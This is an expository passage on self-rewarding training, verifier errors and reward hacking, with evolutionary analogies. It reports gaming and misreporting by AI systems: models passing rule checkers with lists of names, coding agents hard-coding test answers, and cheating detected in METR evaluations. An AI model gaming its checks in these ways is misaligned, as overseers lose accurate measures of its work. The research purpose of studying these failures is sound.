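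*Co-rewarding* rewords each problem and uses the model's answers to each version to reward its answers to the other, which made training steadier. Rewording can expose an answer that depends on the phrasing, but not a misconception that applies to both versions.

True answers also help during training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) substantially reduced the collapse by supplying them for carefully chosen problems on which the vote was wrong. But the researchers already knew which votes were wrong, and a training run without an answer key would first have to identify those problems.

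Small problem sets are a partial exception. When Shafayat et al. trained their model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it came to give the same answer to a given problem nearly every time, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest that training barely changes the model once the votes are unanimous, whereas a large set keeps supplying new problems that push it toward giving the same answer to every problem. He et al. report that small sets can prevent collapse even if all the initial majority answers are wrong, but the small Qwen model's failure on the 2025 AIME shows that they don't always prevent it.

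### Why does self-selection work at first?

One explanation is that judging an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Song and colleagues call this difference the generation–verification gap and consider it the key to self-improvement. If a model can recognise good answers that it only sometimes produces, training it on the answers it selects should make it produce good ones more often. The gains should stop once the model is no better at judging answers than at producing them.

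Sun and colleagues turn this idea into a model of the whole training process. Let $U_s$ be the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary responses and $U_v$ the uncertainty of the ones it selects, with lower values standing for higher capability. Both fall during training at rates that depend on the gap between them:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E$$

Here $E$ increases with the gap $G = U_s - U_v$, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the solver catches up with the judge. If $E$ is roughly linear in $G$, the gap shrinks exponentially toward a limit. For example, if the gap halves with each pass through the data, half of the total gain comes in the first pass and a quarter in the second.

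The solver's final level depends on how much the judge improves during training. Suppose $U_s$ starts at 1.0 and $U_v$ at 0.7, and the gap closes completely. If the judge never improves, the solver stops at 0.7. If the solver improves twice as fast as the judge, both end at 0.4. A larger initial gap leaves more room for improvement, and a better outside judge can raise the limit. Sun and colleagues find that when outside help is scarce, the stage of training at which developers use it makes little difference.

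They report that these curves fit the training of several language models. But the curves describe uncertainty, and a model can have no uncertainty while giving the same wrong answer every time. The equations also assume that both capabilities keep improving, so they describe how gains level off but not the later fall in accuracy.

Evidence from self-correction suggests that the gap is often small. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises experiments in which models reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models could not reliably fix their mistakes, and their answers often got worse. Repeated self-criticism also tended to stop helping after a few rounds.

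The gap should be larger on tasks where checking is much simpler than solving. He and colleagues have preliminary evidence that self-verification on such tasks keeps improving a model without the usual collapse. They classify this reward as external because it relies on the structure of the task instead of the model's confidence. If the model does the checking itself, however, the reward is still internal by the test in the first section, although it contains fewer errors because checking is easy.

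#### Sharpening

The other explanation does not require the model to be a good judge. Huang, Block et al. (2025) argue that self-improvement works by sharpening, or concentrating probability on outputs the model already rates highly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when the reward is based on a vote, continued training on a single problem drives the probability of the most common answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. He et al. extend the analysis to the other voting and confidence rewards they study and find that all of them sharpen the model's initial preferences.

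Sharpening alone can produce a large gain. Suppose a model faces 100 problems and, whenever it gets a particular problem wrong, gives the same wrong answer. It is right 60% of the time on 70 of the problems and 30% of the time on the other 30.

| | Before training | After complete sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, on the 70 easier problems | 60% | 100% |
| Single attempt, on the 30 harder problems | 30% | 0% |
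| Single attempt, on all 100 | 51% | 70% |
| Coverage with many attempts | Nearly 100% | 70% |

A single attempt now does as well as a vote over many attempts did before. *SeRL* (2025) gives this as one purpose of the method, because running a model once takes much less compute than running it many times. But the model has lost all the correct answers that were in the minority. This is the same effect of weighting answers by their frequency that was described in the section on selection, now spread over many problems.

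The account also predicts that single-attempt accuracy will rise only to the accuracy of the original vote, and that the vote's own accuracy will not change. But this limit did not hold in TTRL, where the vote's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

### Can wrong votes produce a better model?

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to training on many problems at once. In each step of their experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 16 solutions to each of 256 problems, and a single parameter update used all of them. They estimate that in batches like this, a problem's own solutions cause less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. The other problems cause the rest, so one wrong vote has little effect even on its own problem.

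The effect of wrong votes depends on whether they push the parameters in the same direction. Pushes in unrelated directions partly cancel, as random sampling errors do. If 256 votes each push by one unit, the combined push is only about 16 units when the directions are unrelated, but 256 when they are the same. In the first batch, the errors caused by wrong votes had almost no shared direction, while the updates based on true answers did share one.

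Correct votes can therefore teach the model a general habit, such as working carefully through algebra, that also helps on problems where the vote was wrong. The majority answer was wrong on 76 problems in the first batch, but Wilson and colleagues calculate that the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. They also tested the model on 66 difficult problems outside its training set where the original majority answer was wrong. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between votes would explain.

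They then tested the explanation by corrupting true labels in two ways. Reversing 20% of the labels at random did not change the expected direction of the update. They also reversed 20% by a rule based on length, marking long correct solutions as wrong and short incorrect ones as right. This reduced the update's agreement with the true direction from 1 to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the rule reversed 31% of the labels, agreement fell to −0.13, so training would have made the model slightly worse. A systematic bias in the verifier is therefore much more harmful than random mistakes at the same rate.

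This is the best case for self-selection, because it shows how a model could correct some majority answers that were wrong at the start. However, true answers still gave better results:

| Gain after 20 steps, in percentage points | Trained on majority votes | Trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single attempt | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Accuracy of a vote over 64 attempts | 2.6 | 9.9 |

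Voting provided about nine tenths of the gain for a single attempt but only about a quarter of the gain for the majority vote. It made the model give its majority answer more consistently but was much less effective at changing that answer. Doubling the number of problems per step did not close the gap.

The training runs were also very short. Shafayat and colleagues saw their model decline on DAPO only after 400 steps. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between individual updates does not guarantee the same outcome over a long run. Over the nine steps they examined, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

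A gradual change in the model's errors could explain both the early gains and the later collapse. At first, the model makes different mistakes on different problems, and these largely cancel. Once it begins to favour one answer to every problem, such as 0, the wrong votes point in the same direction and reinforce each other. The collapsed models gave the same answer to every problem, which fits this explanation, but nobody has measured the direction of the errors throughout a collapse.

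Studies also disagree about whether fixed votes work as well as new ones. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes, which come from the original model, are nearly as accurate as new ones but deliver far less of the useful update. Shafayat and colleagues got similar final accuracy from both. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so it is unclear which result is more general.

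### What can a closed loop learn?

A general argument against self-selection uses the data-processing inequality, which is the formal version of the earlier point that processing cannot create information about the outside world. Let $W$ be some unknown fact about the world, $M$ everything a training loop starts with, and $Y$ whatever it produces. If the loop receives nothing else that depends on $W$, then

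$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A model that does not know who won yesterday's football match cannot find out by answering the question a thousand times and taking a vote.

Zenil and colleagues accept the inequality but object to using it as proof that computation alone is useless. They imagine a list of $n$ positions, all containing 0 except for one that contains a 1. The complete list determines where the 1 is. A learner with time to inspect only $b$ positions obtains, on average,

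$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits about its location. With 1,024 positions, the full answer is worth 10 bits. Inspecting half of them gives 5.5 bits, because the learner has an even chance of finding the 1 and otherwise only halves the number of places it could be. Inspecting the rest provides the other 4.5 bits, although the list has not changed. Zenil and colleagues call what a learner can extract with a given amount of computation its accessible information. More computation can increase it up to the total the data contain.

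For mathematics, this total is usually enough. A well-posed problem already determines its answer, so the inequality doesn't limit how many problems a model could learn to solve. The model lacks an efficient way to get from the question to the answer. Without new information about the world, a closed loop can therefore make the model more reliable at methods it sometimes uses correctly, teach it to apply a method from one type of problem to another, or train it to give quickly an answer that used to take a long calculation, as AlphaGo Zero did with its search.

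A model might answer a new question about the world by combining two published findings from its training data and working out a consequence that nobody has noticed. But if the training data are compatible with two outcomes, only an observation can show which is right.

The experiments with votes were not completely closed either, because people wrote the problems, which show the model what kinds of question matter. He et al. also describe methods that reward a model for correctly predicting the next part of a human-written text. These methods need no labels, but the text is still an external signal because its next words do not depend on the model.

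A signal can be informative and still be wrong. A weather forecaster who is wrong every day provides as much information about rain as one who is always right, because anyone who knows the forecasts are always wrong can reverse them. The inequality would allow a closed loop to reverse them too, but nothing in the forecasts shows that this is needed. Checking the weather on a few days would show it. Similarly, Shafayat and colleagues used about 170 true answers to decide when to stop, although the model had learned its mathematics elsewhere.

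### When agreement is the only criterion

Gilestro simulated 60 agents, each with 12 genes, that could be scored on true fitness, agreement or a mixture of the two. Each gene's value depended on the agent's other genes, so an agent could reach a point where no small change helped even though much better combinations existed. The population evolved for 80 generations, and Gilestro repeated the experiment 12 times. In the full version, the score was based partly on true fitness, agents could combine their genes, and selection protected diversity. This population came close to the best possible combination.

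Gilestro then removed one mechanism at a time. Without combining genes, the population got stuck on inferior solutions, and it settled too early on a worse one when diversity was not protected. These failures are more informative than the wrong consensus the agents reached when scored only on agreement, because that consensus was built into the setup. Gilestro did not vary the mutation rates or the selection method, so the size of each effect may depend on those choices.

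The simulation is weak evidence about language models because, with fitness removed from the score, nothing in it favours a correct consensus over an incorrect one. But a language model's common answers are often correct, because it learned from human writing, much of which people had already checked. The model relies on those earlier checks, much as the animal in the first section relies on its memory of which berries made it ill.

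But the world still tests the animal's judgement. If the animal moves somewhere with unfamiliar poisonous berries, a bad preference can kill it. A model that trains on its own votes can develop a bad preference and get a higher reward for it.

He et al. train models on their own signals until they collapse and count the steps. Models that last longer tend to gain more from later reinforcement learning with true answers. The count measures how well a model's confidence matched correctness before the self-training began, so developers can use it to choose a model without running the full reinforcement learning.

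## What happens when the model can exploit the signal that selects it?

An external verifier keeps a model from being rewarded merely for agreeing with itself, but it is only a proxy for what its designer wants. Unit tests are a proxy for whether a program works. A reward model is a proxy for human judgement, trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Selection favours whatever the proxy accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its reward through these mistakes instead of doing the task. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

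A biased verifier can harm a model even if the model never searches for the verifier's weaknesses, as the digit experiment showed. The damage can be much worse if some outputs pass because of a weakness and the next model learns to produce more of them.

### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose 1% of a model's programs are correct, another 0.1% are wrong but pass the tests through some trick, and the tests reject the rest. Ten of every eleven accepted programs are then correct, so the tests look reliable. If the next model copied the accepted programs exactly, the ratio of correct to wrong programs would stay at ten to one, because both kinds pass every time.

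The ratio changes if the trick is easier to reproduce. A correct program has to be worked out afresh for each new problem, while the same trick may work on all of them. Suppose the next model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a correct program and 90% of its attempts at the trick, and the failed attempts don't pass. The odds of a trick against a correct program then triple each round:

$$\frac{\text{tricks}}{\text{correct programs}} = \frac{0.1}{1}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^t$$

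| Rounds of training | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Pass rate | Tricks among accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 27% | 8% | 35% | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | 21% | 44% | 47% |
| 3 | 16% | 43% | 58% | 73% |
| 4 | 8% | 66% | 74% | 89% |
| 5 | 3% | 80% | 83% | 96% |

The pass rate rises in every round, but the share of correct programs peaks after the first. The trick spread because more of its copies worked, even though the tests never scored it higher than a correct solution.

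A trick this rare may not appear in a batch of 1,000 programs, but it almost certainly appears in a batch of 10,000. Generating more candidates therefore helps developers find both rare correct solutions and rare tricks.

### Measured reward and true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges, and its scores counted as the true, or "gold", reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by this gold model. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked both their scores and the gold scores.

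The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They described the gold score by two formulas, one for picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain disappears at twice that distance. Picking the best of $n$ answers gives a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. So if the gold score peaked at $n = 100$, the gain would disappear at about $n = 5$ million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its predictions up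 to $n = 60{,}000$.

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, and each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of quality. If the two vary equally, half of every gain is real, which is disappointing but never negative. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to prefer length and keeps preferring it after the extra length has stopped helping.

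Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the type of formula used for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization in these methods.

### Which mistakes can a model exploit?

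A verifier's error rate says surprisingly little about the harm it will do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the outcome depends mainly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. If errors are random, they weaken the training signal by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct ones it rejects. Learning slows down but still goes in the right direction as long as $J$ is positive. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% without the errors.

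In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers with errors that a model could exploit. The model had to add and subtract decimals, and the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model started its answers with that word and otherwise mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "python", the model wrote code, made up the code's output and got almost everything wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64% with "Certainly" and below 1% with "python", compared with 86% under a correct verifier.

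The two words had different effects because they came with different habits. Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a given phrase were better or worse than average before training, and by how much. Rewarding a common phrase that went with good answers stopped progress early, because every answer passed and the model had nothing left to learn from. Rewarding a common phrase that went with bad answers made the model collapse. Rare phrases that went with bad answers usually disappeared, because correct answers spread faster.

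A lower error rate also did not always help. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the truth. When the researchers made it accept errors on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the resulting model was worse, probably because the verifier pushed all the answers in the same direction.

These researchers planted the errors, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a popular set of short Python problems with about three tests each. Zhang trained the same small model either on those tests or on a larger set with about 105 per problem. The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.4 percentage points, and Zhang confirmed that about 48% of the 2,821 suspect programs rewarded by those tests were wrong. Yet the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new problems, and the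 wrong programs did not become more common during training.

The likely reason is that the model had no common trick to copy. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. These mistakes were probably no easier to reproduce than correct programs. But the models in this study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the main runs lasted only 400 steps. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

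### Passing the test without solving the task

Stronger models find common tricks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a general rule that explained the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier checked only whether the rule gave every train the right direction, so a model could pass by listing the trains that went east.

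To detect such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and applied the same answer again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. GPT-5 and other models trained with verifiable rewards sometimes submitted lists, while the models without this training never did. The lists were more common on harder problems. They also increased with GPT-5-mini's reasoning setting, from none at the lowest to 32 at the medium and 84 at the highest.

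A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause because its two runs differed only in the verifier. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the trains. The first copy increasingly passed without finding a rule, and the second did not. The experiment used only one kind of puzzle.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by having them build 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined those features. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did far worse on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between the two scores (the 90th percentile) grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Giving the agents more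 attempts did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

SpecBench counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which probably overstates the amount of hacking. A programmer who honestly builds each feature but fails to make them work together would also show a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures were honest. Some cases were clearly reward hacking, though. One agent's "compiler" was 2,900 lines of code that looked up the answers to the visible tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, also observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. In some experiments, agents have acted on the scoring system itself.

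Exploitation also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

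| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The usual method may underestimate the model, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Excluding the attempts with cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks.

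### How well do the remedies work?

A stricter verifier is an obvious remedy, and it worked in the train puzzles, where renaming removed the one trick that mattered. In Zhang's experiment, the larger set of tests removed the inflated scores but hardly improved the model, because the weaker tests had done it little harm.

Developers can also look for mistakes in a checker before training a model against it. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers designed to fool maths and code checkers, then compared the checkers with stricter versions. The stricter versions rejected all the wrong answers that had got through, but Ray did not train a model against them. A stricter checker may also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective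 and rejected the reference solution.

Language models that act as judges are harder to repair. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers found short phrases that fooled a judge and trained it to resist them. Eight training runs had collapsed with the original judge because it accepted wrong answers, many of them empty. The improved judge prevented all eight collapses, and the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training fell from 655 to 42. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. KataGo's defences failed in a similar way when researchers trained new adversaries.

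A second verifier that plays no part in training can reveal when a model is exploiting the first. Hidden tests revealed this in SpecBench, though Gabor and colleagues found that they added little to a language-model judge, which was already very good at recognising clear cases. The second verifier must also make different mistakes from the first. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained against one judge also fooled the stronger judge meant to provide the true score. Another study found that nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

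Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it once every ten steps was enough to keep a model improving when it would otherwise have stopped. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and in most cases the model still produced the rewarded phrase, now alongside correct reasoning.

The third remedy is to optimise less. In the worked example, the model is best after one round. But the pass rate is still rising at that point, so developers need some true answers to know when to stop, as they did when models trained on their own votes. Gao and colleagues found that the RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It did not improve the score at any given distance from the original model.

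How far a model can safely go depends on how much the reward model knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in an idealised setting, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among the possible answers, $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given question. The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of $N$ normally distributed values lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average.

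The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Increasing the number of relevant answers from a thousand to a million doubles the permitted divergence and raises the possible gain by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues found that this relationship fitted very well in experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, although their true reward, like Gao and colleagues', came from a larger model.

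Collecting new human judgements during training should help more, because the reward model can then train on judgements of the current model's answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same optimisation over $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold score. They did not test this, and the formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

There is little evidence that these remedies work. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

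### Can evolution be cheated?

Evolution exploits mistakes just as readily when a person writes the fitness function. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes and selects among them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories of the results. In 1994, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, so he selected them for average speed over ten seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Another researcher selected for jumping by measuring how high a creature's lowest block rose. Some winners were long poles with a heavy head that tipped over and swung their feet into the air. A system for repairing a faulty sorting program made it always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted.

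The collection consists of the best of 90 submissions, so it can't show how often this happens, but Lehman and colleagues think misjudged fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in the field. The researchers usually fixed the problem by changing the function, sometimes more than once. (Lehman and colleagues also call the underlying problem Campbell's law. It is named after Donald Campbell, the same psychologist who proposed blind variation and selective retention.)

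In one of the stories, both a proxy and real reproduction select the organisms. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway. The surviving organisms didn't replicate when given the test's fixed inputs, but replicated quickly once they were back in the population. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast each lineage actually replicated.

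The organisms could exploit Ofria's test because it was only a proxy for their replication rate. They could not exploit replication itself in this way, because natural fitness consists only of leaving copies, and an organism that leaves more copies through a trick has still left more. A cuckoo chick gains real fitness by exploiting its hosts' habit of feeding whatever begs in their nest. The proxy here is the hosts' habit, which normally helps their own young. A cancer cell also gains real fitness, since it leaves more descendants than its neighbours until the body dies.

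Natural fitness is immune to this kind of cheating only because it isn't a proxy for anything else, so it doesn't guarantee anything a designer might want. Tapeworms have lost their guts and many cave fish have lost their eyes because animals with simpler bodies reproduced better where they lived. A hare that runs from every rustle is usually wrong about the fox, but it may outlive a hare that waits to be sure. Developers who want correct proofs or working programs can't rely on reproduction to select them, so they have to write a test that can itself be wrong.

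## Does evolution select against a reality it does not generate?

Organisms can't cheat natural fitness, but they can influence which of them reproduce. Beavers build the ponds they live in, parasites evolve in response to their hosts, and peahens' taste in tails helps determine which peacocks breed. These examples count against the idea that evolution tests variants against a world their lineage did not make.

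### Organisms that change what selects them

In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) argue that the environment and the organism "actively codetermine each other". They attack the classical Darwinian picture, in which mutations arise whether or not the organism needs them and the environment determines which ones survive. In that picture, the environment changes through geology and weather, by its own laws, and organisms are merely where the independent forces of mutation and environment meet.

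Lewontin expressed the difference in two pairs of equations, which Fromhage and Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, reproduce. In the classical pair,

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(E)$$

where $O$ is the state of the organisms and $E$ the state of their environment. Lewontin replaced the second equation with $dE/dt = g(O,E)$, so that what organisms do today affects the selection on their descendants.

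Fromhage and Houston doubt that any evolutionist ever believed the first pair. Darwin wrote a book about how earthworms are adapted to soil that earthworms have made. But people who say that a lineage faces a world it did not make have something close to the first pair in mind, and the first pair is wrong as a description of nature.

In *Niche Construction* (2003), Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman built a theory on Lewontin's idea. Niche construction is the process by which organisms modify the selection pressures on themselves or others through their metabolism, activities and choices. The authors call it "a second major participant in evolution", after natural selection. The modification has to last to affect evolution, either because each generation repeats it, as spiders do when they rebuild their webs, or because its results accumulate over generations.

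Earthworms evolved from freshwater animals and have kept much of that physiology. According to *Multiple routes to adaptation*, they still produce large amounts of dilute urine, which puts them at risk of drying out on land. They survive because their burrowing makes the soil hold water less tightly, so they can draw it into their bodies. They also drag leaves underground and mix them with mineral soil, which changes the soil's structure and chemistry over many generations.

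The worms therefore produce much of the soil that selects them. But they do not determine how tightly a given soil holds water, how fast water leaves a worm's body, or how much a worm can lose before it dies. If a mutant burrows badly and dries out, it does not matter how many other worms burrow the same way.

Similarly, a beaver dam can outlast the beavers that built it, and it changes the selection on traits as different as social behaviour and vulnerability to disease (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016, *An introduction to niche construction theory*). Beavers create the deep water but do not control how water resists a paddling foot.

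Organisms can also weaken selection. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* (Svensson, 2017) gives the example of *Anolis* lizards, which move to warmer places when cold and so partly escape selection for cold tolerance. Their behaviour changes which temperatures they experience, but doesn't change how a given temperature affects their bodies.

Showing that such changes have affected evolution is harder than showing that they occur. Laland and colleagues admit that for many nests and burrows, nobody has demonstrated any effect on the evolution of the builder or of any other species. In the best-researched case, people took up dairy farming, and genes that let adults digest the sugar in milk then spread among them. Although people chose to keep cattle and drink milk, they had no control over which of them could digest it.

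### Is niche construction a second source of adaptation?

In *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014), one advocate and four sceptics jointly set out their disagreements. They all agree that niche construction happens. The sceptics object that an evolutionary process has to change gene frequencies, and they count four that do: mutation and migration, which supply variation, and selection and drift, which sort it. Only selection explains adaptation. Niche construction can cause selection, but so can a change in the climate, which nobody calls an evolutionary process.

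Laland, the advocate, replies that niche construction differs from a change in the climate because organisms don't alter their surroundings at random. They act on inherited or learned information about what they need, and so give selection a consistent direction. He also argues that this view has led to discoveries. Researchers sympathetic to niche construction helped to establish that dairy farming came before the spread of the genes for digesting milk, when many biologists had long believed the reverse.

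The two sides also disagree about whether niche construction systematically makes environments suit organisms, as selection makes organisms suit environments. The sceptics see no reason it should. Parasites that compete for the same host, for example, can kill it sooner than is good for any of them. Laland accepts such cases but expects niche construction to help the constructor on average, at least in the short term, because selection or learning would eliminate the information behind a behaviour if it did more harm than good.

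In that reply, selection is the ultimate explanation. An inherited building habit is useful because earlier selection removed less useful ones, so the habit is one of Campbell's vicarious selectors.

Fromhage and Houston use imaginary beavers to make the critics' case. Suppose beavers on dry land evolved flat tails and webbed feet by drift, then started building dams for no adaptive reason. The ponds would make their tails and feet useful, but the environment would fit the animal only by coincidence. If selection instead favoured the dam-builders because they already had those tails and feet, ordinary selection would explain the fit.

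They also question whether a finished dam improves the fit between beavers and their environment. If people filled the landscape with dams, beavers would gain nothing from being able to build them, and selection would act against that ability if it reduced their fitness at all. In this sense, beavers are adapted to streams that don't yet have a dam.

Lewontin's deeper worry was that the classical theory of adaptation "depends absolutely on the problem preexisting the solution", whereas organisms keep changing their problems. Fromhage and Houston answer that improvement can accumulate as long as the criterion for it stays the same. They define that criterion as the number of offspring, each weighted by its expected contribution to the future gene pool. An animal with half as many offspring as its rival does better if each is expected to contribute three times as much, because $0.5 \times 3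 = 1.5$. This criterion can stay the same while ponds, soils and rivals change.

Niche construction still makes evolution harder to predict. In some models, a building habit spreads even though the habit itself lowers fitness. It changes the surroundings so that another trait becomes useful, and if builders carry that trait more often than non-builders, the habit spreads along with it. According to *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, critics of the wider movement that includes niche construction still complain that it has made no unique or superior predictions. The dispute is mostly about what to call a cause, and neither side claims that a population can keep its members alive by altering a standard.

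These cases create a problem for the first section's test of an external signal. In that test, we hold one output fixed, change the model, and check whether the verdict can change. If we hold one beaver fixed and change the others, its chances of surviving and reproducing can change a lot, because the others may have built a pond. By that test, much of natural selection is not an external signal.

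Beavers change a good swimmer's chances of surviving and reproducing by flooding a valley, which changes the environment. But when a model's answers are graded by majority vote among themselves, an answer's grade can change just because the model gives a different answer more often, even if the problem stays the same.

### When the environment is evolving too

Much of any species' environment consists of other species, which also evolve. As its enemies and competitors adapt, a species may have to keep adapting just to survive. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice has to keep running to stay where she is.

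A simple model shows how hosts and parasites can chase each other in this way. There are two types of host, A and B, and two types of parasite, each of which can infect only one type of host. If $q$ is the share of parasites that infect type A, the fitness of an A host is $1 - 0.5q$ and that of a B host is $1 - 0.5(1-q)$. A parasite reproduces only if it lands on a host it can infect. Starting with 60% A hosts and equal numbers of the two parasites gives:

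| Generation | Hosts of type A | Parasites that infect type A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 42% | 75% |
| 7 | 28% | 31% |
| 10 | 59% | 7% |
| 13 | 87% | 54% |

The parasite that attacks the more common type of host spreads because it has more hosts to infect. That type of host then declines, which leaves the parasite short of hosts, so the parasite declines too and the host recovers. Selection acts in nearly every generation, yet neither type of host is better adapted at the end than at the beginning. Drift complicates the cycle in a real population, because a type that falls to a few percent may disappear.

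In 2007, Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues reported evidence of such a chase in nature. They revived water fleas and their bacterial parasites from successive layers of mud at the bottom of a pond. On average, the parasites were better at infecting water fleas from their own layer than those from earlier or later ones.

The hosts in the model determine how common each type of host is, and so which parasite will spread next, but whether a parasite can get into a host's cells depends on the molecules on both sides. A parasite also differs from the opponent in self-play because it belongs to another lineage and doesn't share the host's weaknesses. It gains from any weakness it finds in the host, as the adversaries did against KataGo. Coevolution makes the environment less stable, but it also makes a lineage's weaknesses more likely to be selected against.

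#### When it pays to be rare

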